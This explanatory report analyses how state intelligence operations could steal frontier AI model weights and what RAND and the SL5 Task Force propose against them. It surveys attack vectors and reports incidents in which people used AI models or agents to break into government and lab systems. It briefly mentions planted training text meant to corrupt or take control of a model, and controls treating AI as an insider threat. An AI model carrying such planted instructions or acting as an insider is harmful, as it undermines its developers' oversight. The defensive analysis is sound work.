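# Protecting AI Model Weights Against Top-Priority State Operations

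## Who would carry out a top-priority operation against model weights, and what could they do?

The weights of an AI model are the billions of numbers it learns during training and uses to produce its replies. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer, so AI companies try to keep the weights of their best models secret. Good commercial security stops most thieves, but it may not stop a leading state that assigns its best people to the theft for years. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, called such an effort a top-priority operation and the protection needed against it Security Level 5 (SL5). The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI labs, government specialists and data-centre operators, adopted the term. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements.

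Stealing weights spares the thief the cost of producing them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while having a model process a thousand tokens (fragments of words) costs less than half a cent. Both models are long out of date, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of using it still matters to a thief. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, says that a thief running the model also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's refusals with further training.

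### A large file in constant use

Frontier weights take up terabytes of storage, and RAND expected them to grow. Their size helps the defender, because nobody can memorise them and a transfer that large stands out on a monitored network.

Constant use makes model weights easier to steal. RAND considers five settings in which a company has to protect them: the training cluster, while the model is still learning; research, such as fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose); internal use by staff; customer access over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests to the model and returns its answers; and copies that some customers run on their own premises.

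A company that sells access to a model has to keep the weights loaded in the memory of many machines at all hours, with some path from those machines to the public and engineers on hand to fix them. It therefore can't just encrypt the file, lock the disk in a vault and give the key to a few people. But hardly anyone who uses the weights needs to read them, so a narrow interface can accept a prompt and return text without letting anyone copy the file. This is partly why RAND considers weights easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data.

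The leaks that RAND could cite in 2024, of Meta's Llama and a model from the French firm Mistral, are poor evidence about spies. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that both companies had been sharing copies fairly freely.

### The adversary

RAND classifies attackers by the resources available to a single operation, on a scale it calls operational capacity (OC). OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. It also includes insiders, who have fewer resources but start with access. OC4 is a routine operation by a strong intelligence service, with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, plus legal cover and the power to intercept communications. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

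OC5 is the top-priority operation, which RAND describes as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations. They spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and they use infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades. Those existing resources may matter more than the money. Outsiders tend to include the full cost of acquiring the tools when they estimate what a break-in costs, but a service that already has the tools pays only to use them again.

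An operation at the $1 billion ceiling would be a large expense even for a state. RAND notes that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year. The operation would equal more than a quarter of the US figure, though the spending would be spread over several years. Few states could afford this, and none could do it often, which fits RAND's description of a "handful" of operations.

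It is not publicly known whether any state has made model weights one of its few top priorities. Thiergart and colleagues think the incentive to do so becomes strong as labs approach fully automated AI research, because a model that can help build its successor is worth more to a rival than one that answers customers. There are already signs of more ordinary espionage, though they don't show that an OC5 operation is under way. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs are recruiting from the intelligence agencies, and it cites the head of the firm Strider as saying that spies now target big technology companies as they target countries.

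The five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, at SL2 most opportunistic professionals, at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading state services. The definition of SL5 is more cautious. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints it from the 2024 study, and it says such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" these operations, omitting "claimed" and "most", which makes their target sound firmer than RAND's. People familiar with security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic currently at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security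 Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic disputes the assessments.

### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND's estimates rest mainly on interviews with 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published sources, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories from unauthorised code to human intelligence. The team included most of them because they had been used in the real world, and a few advanced ones because several experts said that cases exist but remain secret.

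Experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The ratings assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, plus whatever particular defence the attack is meant to beat, so they do not predict how an operation would fare against an SL5 facility. "Success" means a useful step towards the weights, which may fall well short of stealing them. An attack that scores 1 can still succeed. If it works one time in ten and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

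Even so, the scores rise sharply with the attacker's capability. Criminal groups and insiders score a 5 on two of the 38 vectors, standard state operations on nine, and top-priority operations on twenty. The score for gaining digital access to an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside world, rises from 2 for a standard state operation to 4 for a top-priority one, so keeping weights offline offers less protection against a top-priority operation.

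RAND counts eight vectors as likely infeasible below OC4 but feasible for states. Nine rows of its own score table fit that description, and its introductory summary speaks of about a dozen. The nine are these:

| Attack vector | Criminals and insiders (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using leverage over a whole organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
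| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels, including leaked signals | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction (working out weights through a model's interface) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deliberate back doors in access-control products | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Much of what a state could do in a top-priority operation is outside what a company's security team normally thinks about. A state can keep an agent in a cover job for years, or send armed people into a building and shield them from prosecution afterwards, which a criminal gang cannot easily do. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state that wants to stay hidden. A lab would have a much harder time if its own government were willing to use its powers at home.

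States are also better than lesser attackers at other dangerous methods that both can use. One is exploiting zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Skilled criminals find these one at a time, but states can collect them in bulk. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules require researchers to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. Three layers of defence might stop an attacker with two zero-days but not one with fifty.

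The risk of an insider leaking the weights depends on how many people have access as well as on how trustworthy each one is. Suppose fifty employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure that each of them won't leak. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Nevo doubts that any lab chief has fifty people who deserve that much confidence.

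In a supply-chain attack, the intruder corrupts something that the target buys or downloads. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, attackers hid a back door in updates to a network-management program. Investigators attribute the operation to a group sponsored by Russian foreign intelligence. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them to exploit by hand.

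Side channels, the least intuitive of these methods, leak information through how a computation runs, such as its timing or power use, rather than through its output. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of RSA encryption, in which squaring a number and multiplying two numbers use different amounts of power, so a recording of the power use can reveal the secret key.

### How much anyone knows about the top class

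The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed especially about side channels and bulk access to zero-days. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts thought standard industry practice already stops the most capable states, while others thought no physically possible defense would. Nevo rejects both extremes, which still leaves most of the range between them open. In Nevo's view, known breaches refute the first position, and the second is overstated because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

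Public cases are not enough to answer this question. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The attacks that do become public are often discovered late; the SolarWinds intruders, for example, had about 14 months inside their targets. Detected operations therefore overrepresent the ones that went wrong.

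States may also have methods that nobody outside has thought of. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers, became public in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that it had known of the technique since about the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. Arguments from secret evidence are hard to check, and intelligence veterans may overrate their old employers. IBM's disclosure is better evidence than an anonymous assurance because the company put its name to it, but a case from the 1970s does not show how large any state's lead is today.

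The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and all the AI-specific vectors as liable to change very rapidly. The scores may already be too low for weaker attackers. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI. Breaking into a company falls far short of copying its weights, but if a commercial model can help a small team this much, it has presumably also helped a state service with a thousand specialists.

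### What a state could take without the file

Even if the weights were perfectly guarded, a state could catch up in other ways, such as distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) reported that six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". RAND had given distillation only a 2 for standard state operations and a 3 for top-priority ones. Those scores now look low, although the advisory describes firms copying capabilities, not reconstructing a whole model.

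The other way is to take the ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the 2024 method to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief of insights isn't slowed down by large files, as a thief of weights is. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design modern language models are based on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its ideas are in code, documents and messages, and in the heads of everyone who has to apply them. The researchers list 44 attack vectors for insights. Six apply only to insights, including drawing an idea out of a researcher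 in conversation and reading it off a screen over someone's shoulder.

Whether model weights or training methods are more valuable to steal depends on the attacker. Stolen weights provide one model that can be used immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every later model if the attacker has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A state able to mount a top-priority operation is more likely than a criminal gang to have these resources, so it may gain more from the method than from the weights. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to train them.

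Thiergart and colleagues count AI research and software among the assets that SL5 must protect, along with the data that go into a model and the answers it produces. But they reserve the strictest isolation for systems with direct access to the weights. Research and development takes place in a larger closed network, where people must be able to share their findings.

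## What protective measures have been proposed?

Two documents describe in detail how a lab might reach SL5. RAND's 2024 study gives a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that experts thought an SL5 system would need. Thiergart and colleagues later drafted a standard, with requirements that a company can put into a building plan or a purchase contract. Both proposals keep training and research on a network with no outside connection and forbid anyone from being alone with the weights. They differ most on whether a lab can still sell access to the protected model.

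### RAND's benchmark

RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a lab aiming for SL5 first has to do everything in the four levels below it. By SL4, it needs a security team of about 100 people, with a veto over products and working arrangements that might weaken security. Changes to the code that handles the weights also have to wait about 24 hours, so that several people can see and block a malicious change.

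RAND proposes that a lab at SL5 keep the weights in only two kinds of place. The one for training and research is a completely isolated network. Taking anything out of it, even a paper document, should be rare and require approval from several people. Disks used to carry data out should hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and no more than 50 gigabytes should leave each month by all routes combined.

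For models that customers or staff use, RAND proposed a sealed device based on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that uses a cryptographic key on request but never reveals it. Organisations that issue the internet's root certificates protect their private keys in a similar way. The AI version would hold the whole model, answer prompts and accept a limited kind of fine-tuning, but have no function for outputting the weights. RAND considered this much more robust than its other approaches, because nobody could reach the weights except through a few fixed operations. But it knew of no such device in 2024, and it left open basic questions, such as how several devices could share a model during training.

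RAND also wants formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component's design meets its specification, for the hardware that the weights' security depends on. To counter side channels, the lab would add noise and delays to external connections and make the model's running time independent of the values of its weights. Armed guards would protect the site at all times. About once a week, inspectors would check every device on the isolated network for drill holes, replaced cables and bugs. All software would come from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. Senior staff would get physical protection and counterintelligence support.

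RAND would require labs to make lost encryption keys impossible to recover. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may give a few engineers, lawyers or compliance staff emergency access to all the keys. This "break glass" access bypasses many defences at once, and some of the people who have it know little about security. Under RAND's policy nobody would have it, so a lab that lost a key would permanently lose whatever that key protected. A careful lab would presumably keep several copies of an expensive model under separate keys, and would then have more copies to guard.

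The whole benchmark rests on expert judgement, since nobody has built the complete system and attacked it. RAND does not present it as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts disagreed most about the top levels, as they did about attackers, and especially about measures that would slow research. Some insisted that the number of people authorised to access the weights must fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

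### The Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of a US nonprofit. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) described a group of around 40 people. By March 2026, the technical track alone had 100. Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though those thanked do not necessarily endorse the text.

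The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. A lab can change its network settings in six months, but it can't design a chip or put up a shielded building in that time. The first draft therefore covers only measures with long lead times.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of the controls have blanks for an organisation to fill in. One, for example, allows unescorted access only to people with a clearance or authorisation that the organisation chooses. The overlay fills this blank with the highest of its five staff tiers and also requires two authorised people to be present at all times. Companies that already use the catalogue can see at once what SL5 would change.

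The web edition by Thiergart and colleagues lists 43 controls in ten families. A lab that met all 43 would still fall short of SL5, because the full standard is to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information. The Task Force has not yet published the mapping to Impact Level 6. Its earlier *SL5 Control Catalog* also started from Impact Level 6 and offered extra sets of controls based on more suspicious assumptions, including "AI as Insider Threat" and "Distrust Construction Firms". The 2026 draft leaves measures specifically for misaligned AI to a later revision. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) records an update on 4 June 2026 that kept the version number at 0.1. The architecture and facility requirements were unchanged from March.

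The architecture has one isolated network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no external connections. The lab uses it for research, training and internal work, and it can join several sites, including city offices, over encrypted links. The Weight Enclaves sit inside it and contain systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal computations). Each enclave must fit within one facility. Enclaves in different places may not connect directly, so staff must carry large transfers between them on encrypted disks.

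This division lets the lab run only a minimum of vetted software in an enclave. On the outer network, people and AI models can still try out code that has not passed full human review, as long as it runs in a confined machine with few privileges.

Red and Black Zones are the physical counterpart of the networks. Every machine and desk connected to the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area built to government rules for secret intelligence. A Black Zone can be in the same building, but it has no network path to protected information.

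The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts, so customers could not use a protected model. This suits the kind of lab Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, which needs its best model mainly for its own research and could still sell access to models it considers less dangerous. The design avoids having to guard a file in constant public use, but it would be very expensive for a company that depends on sales of its best model. RAND tries to preserve those sales, but its proposal relies on a device that did not exist when RAND wrote it.

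| | RAND | Thiergart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the measures protect | Secrecy of the weights | Secrecy, integrity and availability of weights, research, inputs and outputs |
| Customer access to a protected model | Through sealed devices | None |
| Work from other sites | In person, except for production-critical connections | Allowed over encrypted links between Red Zones |
| Data leaving the isolated area | At most 50 gigabytes a month | A hardware limit, with no figure yet |
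| Independent layers of defence | Eight | No number given |

### A fine-tuning run, from the desk to the chip and back

Thiergart and colleagues give no worked example, but their controls imply how an ordinary job would proceed. Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a protected model on chemistry papers the lab has just bought.

The papers go first to a staging area, physically separate from the lab's internal systems. Software there checks them for text planted to corrupt or take control of the model, and staff review all or a sample of what it flags. Only data that pass can move onto the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and they call for research to improve it.

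Thiergart and colleagues' draft places researchers' desks in a Red Zone, which people enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that check that nobody has followed them. The draft bans all wireless devices, including phones. Anyone below the top staff tier also needs a continuous escort from that tier. Thiergart and colleagues describe the tier as one for custodians of the weights, but the escort rule covers every desk on the outer network. Read literally, the rule forces a lab either to clear most of its researchers as custodians, which would make the top tier much less exclusive, or to have custodians escort them all day, which would use up the time of the lab's most trusted people. A later version will probably have to loosen this rule.

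The researcher can write the training code at the desk and try it on a less sensitive model. Before the code can run on the protected model, it must pass testing designed for the threat of a state attack and receive a cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has altered it since approval. If the cluster is at another site, the code travels over a link with at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. The draft's open questions include whether even this can secure a long-distance link against a leading state.

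The next barrier is the boundary of the Weight Enclave, which accepts approved code and requests to the model through controlled interfaces. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve operations on the weights. The AI chip then proves its identity and itself checks the code's signature. It blocks the host computer from accessing its memory and encrypts whatever it sends to other chips, so an attacker who controls the host should still be unable to read the weights.

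The fine-tuned weights stay in the enclave. The researcher gets back measurements and perhaps some sample answers, all of which count towards a hardware cap on outgoing data. Many results are small enough to fit easily under the cap. A log of 100,000 training steps with one four-byte number for each takes up 400 kilobytes, while the weights take up terabytes. Debugging would be harder, because the draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave. If the run crashes halfway, the researcher can't open a terminal to investigate. The lab has to test and sign a new version of the code, and the job has to go through the boundary again.

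### Building a Red Zone

A Red Zone follows the rules for a SCIF, the type of facility where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. The rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) of 2010 and its accompanying technical standards. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered that all SCIFs in the United States meet these rules, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). The order suggests that some government SCIFs did not already meet them.

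Protection starts well outside the zone, with fences, controlled entrances and guarded areas that should give the lab several chances to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the wall. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to consider these outer defenses when choosing a site.

The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. For a SCIF, SAME (2024), a society of US military engineers, describes wall framing that begins at the true floor, meaning the structural floor beneath any raised one. Data centres often run cables and cold air under raised tiles, so a wall that stopped at the tiles would leave a crawl space beneath it.

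The draft bans windows unless safety codes require them, in which case they must not open and must block radio and optical signals. The walls must muffle sound enough to prevent eavesdropping from outside. They also need shielding against compromising emanations, and the power supply needs conditioning so that its fluctuations don't reveal what the machines are doing. Pipes, ducts and power lines must not weaken the enclosure where they pass through it.

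An AI cluster needs far more power and cooling than an office of analysts, so it will have more and larger openings for them. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and additional rules for AI data centres. They have not settled how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share, or whether a Weight Enclave should have its own rack, room or building.

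A lab may not need every part of ICD 705. According to the draft, which parts it needs depends on whether it is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, helps protect conversations about a new training method but does little to protect a weight file of several terabytes.

The draft requires all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone to run through a protected distribution system, a hardened or alarmed conduit for cables, even if the traffic is encrypted. This is stricter than the SCIF rules, which require government facilities to use such a conduit only where data leave the secure area unencrypted. Under the draft's rule, a spy who has a secret way to break the encryption would still have to get through the conduit to the cable.

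The zone needs alarm sensors on every entry point and motion detectors inside. According to Thiergart and colleagues' summary of the SCIF rules, guards have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm where secret material is in open storage, and 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers before they leave. They do not say which limit should apply to AI systems. A cluster that runs all night with the weights in memory is much closer to open storage, so 5 minutes seems the right limit. A 5-minute response helps only if the doors and walls delay an intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive.

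Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the finished building meets the rules. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. RAND had earlier considered government accreditation unnecessary, although it recommends protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, the US category that SCIFs exist to protect, and advises labs to consult the government about the full specifications.

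The argument for self-certification is that a lab can proceed without waiting for an agency, and the walls and alarms work equally well whoever signs the form. But the person signing works for a company that may lose months of research if certification is refused, and may never have seen the methods a foreign service would use against the building. RAND's benchmark partly addresses this by requiring, from SL4 up, outside testers with a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. They could find faults that the company's own officer missed or preferred to overlook. However, a tester hired by the company cannot close the building, so a lab that certifies itself has weaker grounds for claiming SL5 than one that needs approval from an independent authority.

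### What eight layers are worth

RAND expects even good defences to fail sometimes against a state that has many zero-days. It therefore asks for several independent layers of defence, each of which should remain secure even if the attacker has defeated all the others. It asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Layered defenses are attractive because they can work well even when no single layer is very good. Suppose that each of eight layers has a 30% chance of failing against a given operation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all eight fail is 0.3^8, or about 0.0066%, so the attacker would succeed about once in 15,000 attempts.

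Now suppose the attacker also has a 5% chance of finding one weakness that defeats every layer at once. With n layers, the chance of a breach is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3^n. The 30% and 5% are invented for illustration, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values.

| Number of layers | Chance of a breach if layers are independent | Chance of a breach with a 5% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
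| 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 5.0% |

With eight layers, the shared weakness makes a breach more than 700 times as likely. Because of that weakness, going from four layers to eight lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. A lab with four layers would reduce its risk more by halving the chance of a shared weakness to 2.5%, which brings the risk down to about 3.3%. An intelligence service will also deliberately look for such a weakness, because finding one takes less effort than beating eight defences in turn.

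The fine-tuning run passes through many barriers, but several may share a point of failure. The enclave and the chip both accept code because it has a valid signature, so an attacker who gets malicious code signed may pass both checks. Custodians approve operations on the weights and also escort other people through the Red Zone. The two encryption devices come from different suppliers, which protects against a mistake by one company, but if they use the same cipher, a secret method of breaking it defeats both devices.

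Thiergart and colleagues strictly require diverse suppliers only for those encryption devices, and elsewhere ask for them where feasible. The NIST catalogue supports diversity as a defence against shared failures, but warns that a more varied system is harder to manage and can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. A small security team might lose more from such errors than it gains from a second supplier.

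Testing can easily miss a weakness that the layers share. RAND wants reviewers to test each layer separately and to treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. This demanding rule would help a lab estimate the 30% figure, but it would reveal little about the 5%, which would show up only when testers try to get through all the layers with the same stolen signing key or the same corrupt employee. The outbound data cap is valuable partly because it has less in common with the other layers. A physical limit on a connection's speed still holds after an attacker has taken over the software on both ends, unless an insider can also reach and replace the hardware.

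## Why do analysts say that no commercial lab meets this level?

In 2024 RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," and added that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place. A year later, Nevo judged in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan, government or commercial, could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation. This doesn't rule out protecting weights that nobody uses, which may be safe from nearly everyone on a disk in a guarded vault.

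Nevo led the RAND study, so the second statement is not independent of the first. Others have since reached similar conclusions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, rates frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, close to the rating in the Financial Times story. A talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* placed most labs at SL2 or SL3.

Anthropic's published goals fall well short of SL5. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In the May 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that it might become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers "at some point in the future".

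### Parts that nobody had built

RAND's phrase "not possible" means only that a lab using the products on sale and the industry's usual methods couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a capable state. RAND deliberately avoided measures that need novel research or might prove infeasible. But several of the parts still needed development, including the sealed device for serving customers, and the protections built into AI chips were not ready for production in mid-2024.

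Nevo also describes problems that a lab can't solve just by hiring a bigger security team. A leading lab's code can be billions of lines long, far more than people can review by hand. Nevo wants formal verification that organisations without specialists could use on software of that size. The US government also has technology for making hardware resist tampering, but has withheld some of it from companies because it is sensitive.

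Recent tests suggest that a lab could not avoid these problems just by copying the government's own secure networks. In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reported that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, according to an anonymous US official who spoke to the Associated Press. The official cautioned that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had earlier told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Breaking in is a much stronger claim than finding flaws, and the public evidence does not settle which account is right. But if the official is right, networks built to government rules still contain flaws that a well-equipped attacker could find.

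### Safeguards that labs could already use

Labs have also not yet adopted some measures that require no new technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, a rule that machines may run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its network, but enforces the limit at the network level, whereas RAND's SL4 benchmark requires enforcement in hardware. An intruder who takes over the network equipment might be able to remove a network-level limit.

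In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices", including work towards air-gapped operation. It spent most of the effort running real workloads to see how much productivity it would lose. It did not build matching physical security because it gave priority to other work, so a spy could still have attacked the building. The company has begun to put some of the controls into production and plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". This is the most detailed public account of a lab preparing for such conditions, but the prototype was a test of working methods rather than of full protection against spies.

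Labs have good reason to work in this order. RAND advises them to finish one security level before spending heavily on the next, since an attacker will look for the weakest point. But it also says that a lab that must climb several levels within a few years may need to start early on the slowest items. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it aims to harden its internal systems across the board by July 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models arrive. If they arrive as early as it thinks possible, though, even the ordinary hardening may be incomplete.

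In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's vulnerability disclosure programme. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the agents found ways into sales, personnel and IT systems in that time. They got in through other companies' ordinary business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access but said that the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

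The 12-hour figure makes the intrusion sound easier than it was. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Washington Post* reporting, an Anthropic spokesperson said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so alarm over the findings would help it and hurt Anthropic. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's invitation. He thought the researchers had found major problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

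The intrusion shows what a state might collect while trying to reach Anthropic's weights, though it shows little about how well Anthropic guards them. Salary lists and internal messages could help a spy choose which employees to approach, and messages about advanced models might contain research ideas worth stealing in their own right.

Outside suppliers had already caused a problem at Anthropic in April. CBS News reported that the company was investigating unauthorised access to Mythos through a vendor's environment, and that it had found no compromise of its own systems. Using a model without permission is far less serious than copying it. But RAND asks labs to hold their supply chain to their own security standard from SL3 up, so both cases concern protection that a lab should have long before SL5. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository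 using Claude* that the Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI in September reached its repository on GitHub, a service for storing code.

### Work that SL5 would stop

Other gaps exist because labs depend daily on things that SL5 forbids. They currently sell access to their best models over the internet in a way that neither RAND nor the Task Force would allow. Their researchers also rely on commercial software, outside contractors and fairly open access to one another's work.

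In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" in the next one to two years. It still pursued the idea and later built the prototype. But it has not published how much the prototype reduced productivity, which would show whether its doubts were justified.

The problem extends beyond the machines that hold the weights. According to 凤凰网, an Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September objected to the company's reliance on conventional commercial software and argued that nobody should launch such a technology from a private company's Slack groups. Under the SL5 proposals, conversations about protected research would have to move onto the isolated network, where outside services would be unavailable. Researchers would lose familiar tools and could not join these conversations from home.

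*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that proposals which ignore such drawbacks will lead to more inertia, and it recommends that labs survey their staff before tightening the rules. That seems sensible, because researchers who dislike one lab's rules can move to a rival without them.

### Why a company may choose not to pay

A lab has strong reasons to protect its weights, which are among its most valuable assets. But Nevo points out that the lab would bear only a fraction of the harm a breach could cause. For example, if a foreign state planted a back door in a model for use in a future war, the lab's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

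A lab can lose money on security that would be worth buying for society as a whole, because a theft would also harm people outside the lab. Suppose better security would cost a lab $3 billion and lower the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $10 billion, the security would save it $1 billion on average, which is less than the price. If the theft would also cost everyone else $90 billion, the average saving would be $10 billion in total, and the public would want the lab to buy the security. The lab also has to start paying before it can know how dangerous its models will be, since *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives five years of research and development as a possible time to reach SL5.

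Competition makes the problem worse, since a lab that accepts these burdens alone may lose ground to rivals. Anthropic once promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because falling behind would be bad for safety. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the revised policy, gives a RAND security level as one example of such a commitment. Google DeepMind takes a similar position in its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommends high security for models that could automate AI research but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it.

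This argument is strongest when several labs have similar models. A state that fails to steal from the best-guarded lab can then try another, so the careful lab has spent a lot to deny the state very little. The argument is weaker when one lab is far ahead, because the state can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. The leading lab's security therefore matters most even if no other lab follows its example, and that lab is also in the best position to slow down.

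The companies' written commitments in 2025 were weak. Nevo noted that DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI promised no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely. DeepMind has since adopted a third version of its framework, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes in a comparison of 12 companies. Labs may also do more than they promise, but in 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* still found that OpenAI's details about extra security for higher-risk internal models were vague or missing.

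### Would the full list of measures be enough, or too much?

The claim that no lab meets SL5 can mean that no lab has taken the measures in RAND's benchmark, or that no lab could stop most top-priority operations. Good evidence supports the first meaning. The second is harder to establish because RAND's experts disagreed about how well security measures work. Their opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures are enough against every attacker to the view that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority operation.

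Known breaches count against the view that SL3 is enough and that a lab that has fully reached it would waste money on SL5. They include severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Defenders of SL3 could reply that the intruders did not always reach the best-protected systems, but they would still have to explain why an AI lab should do better than an intelligence agency against an attacker with years to prepare.

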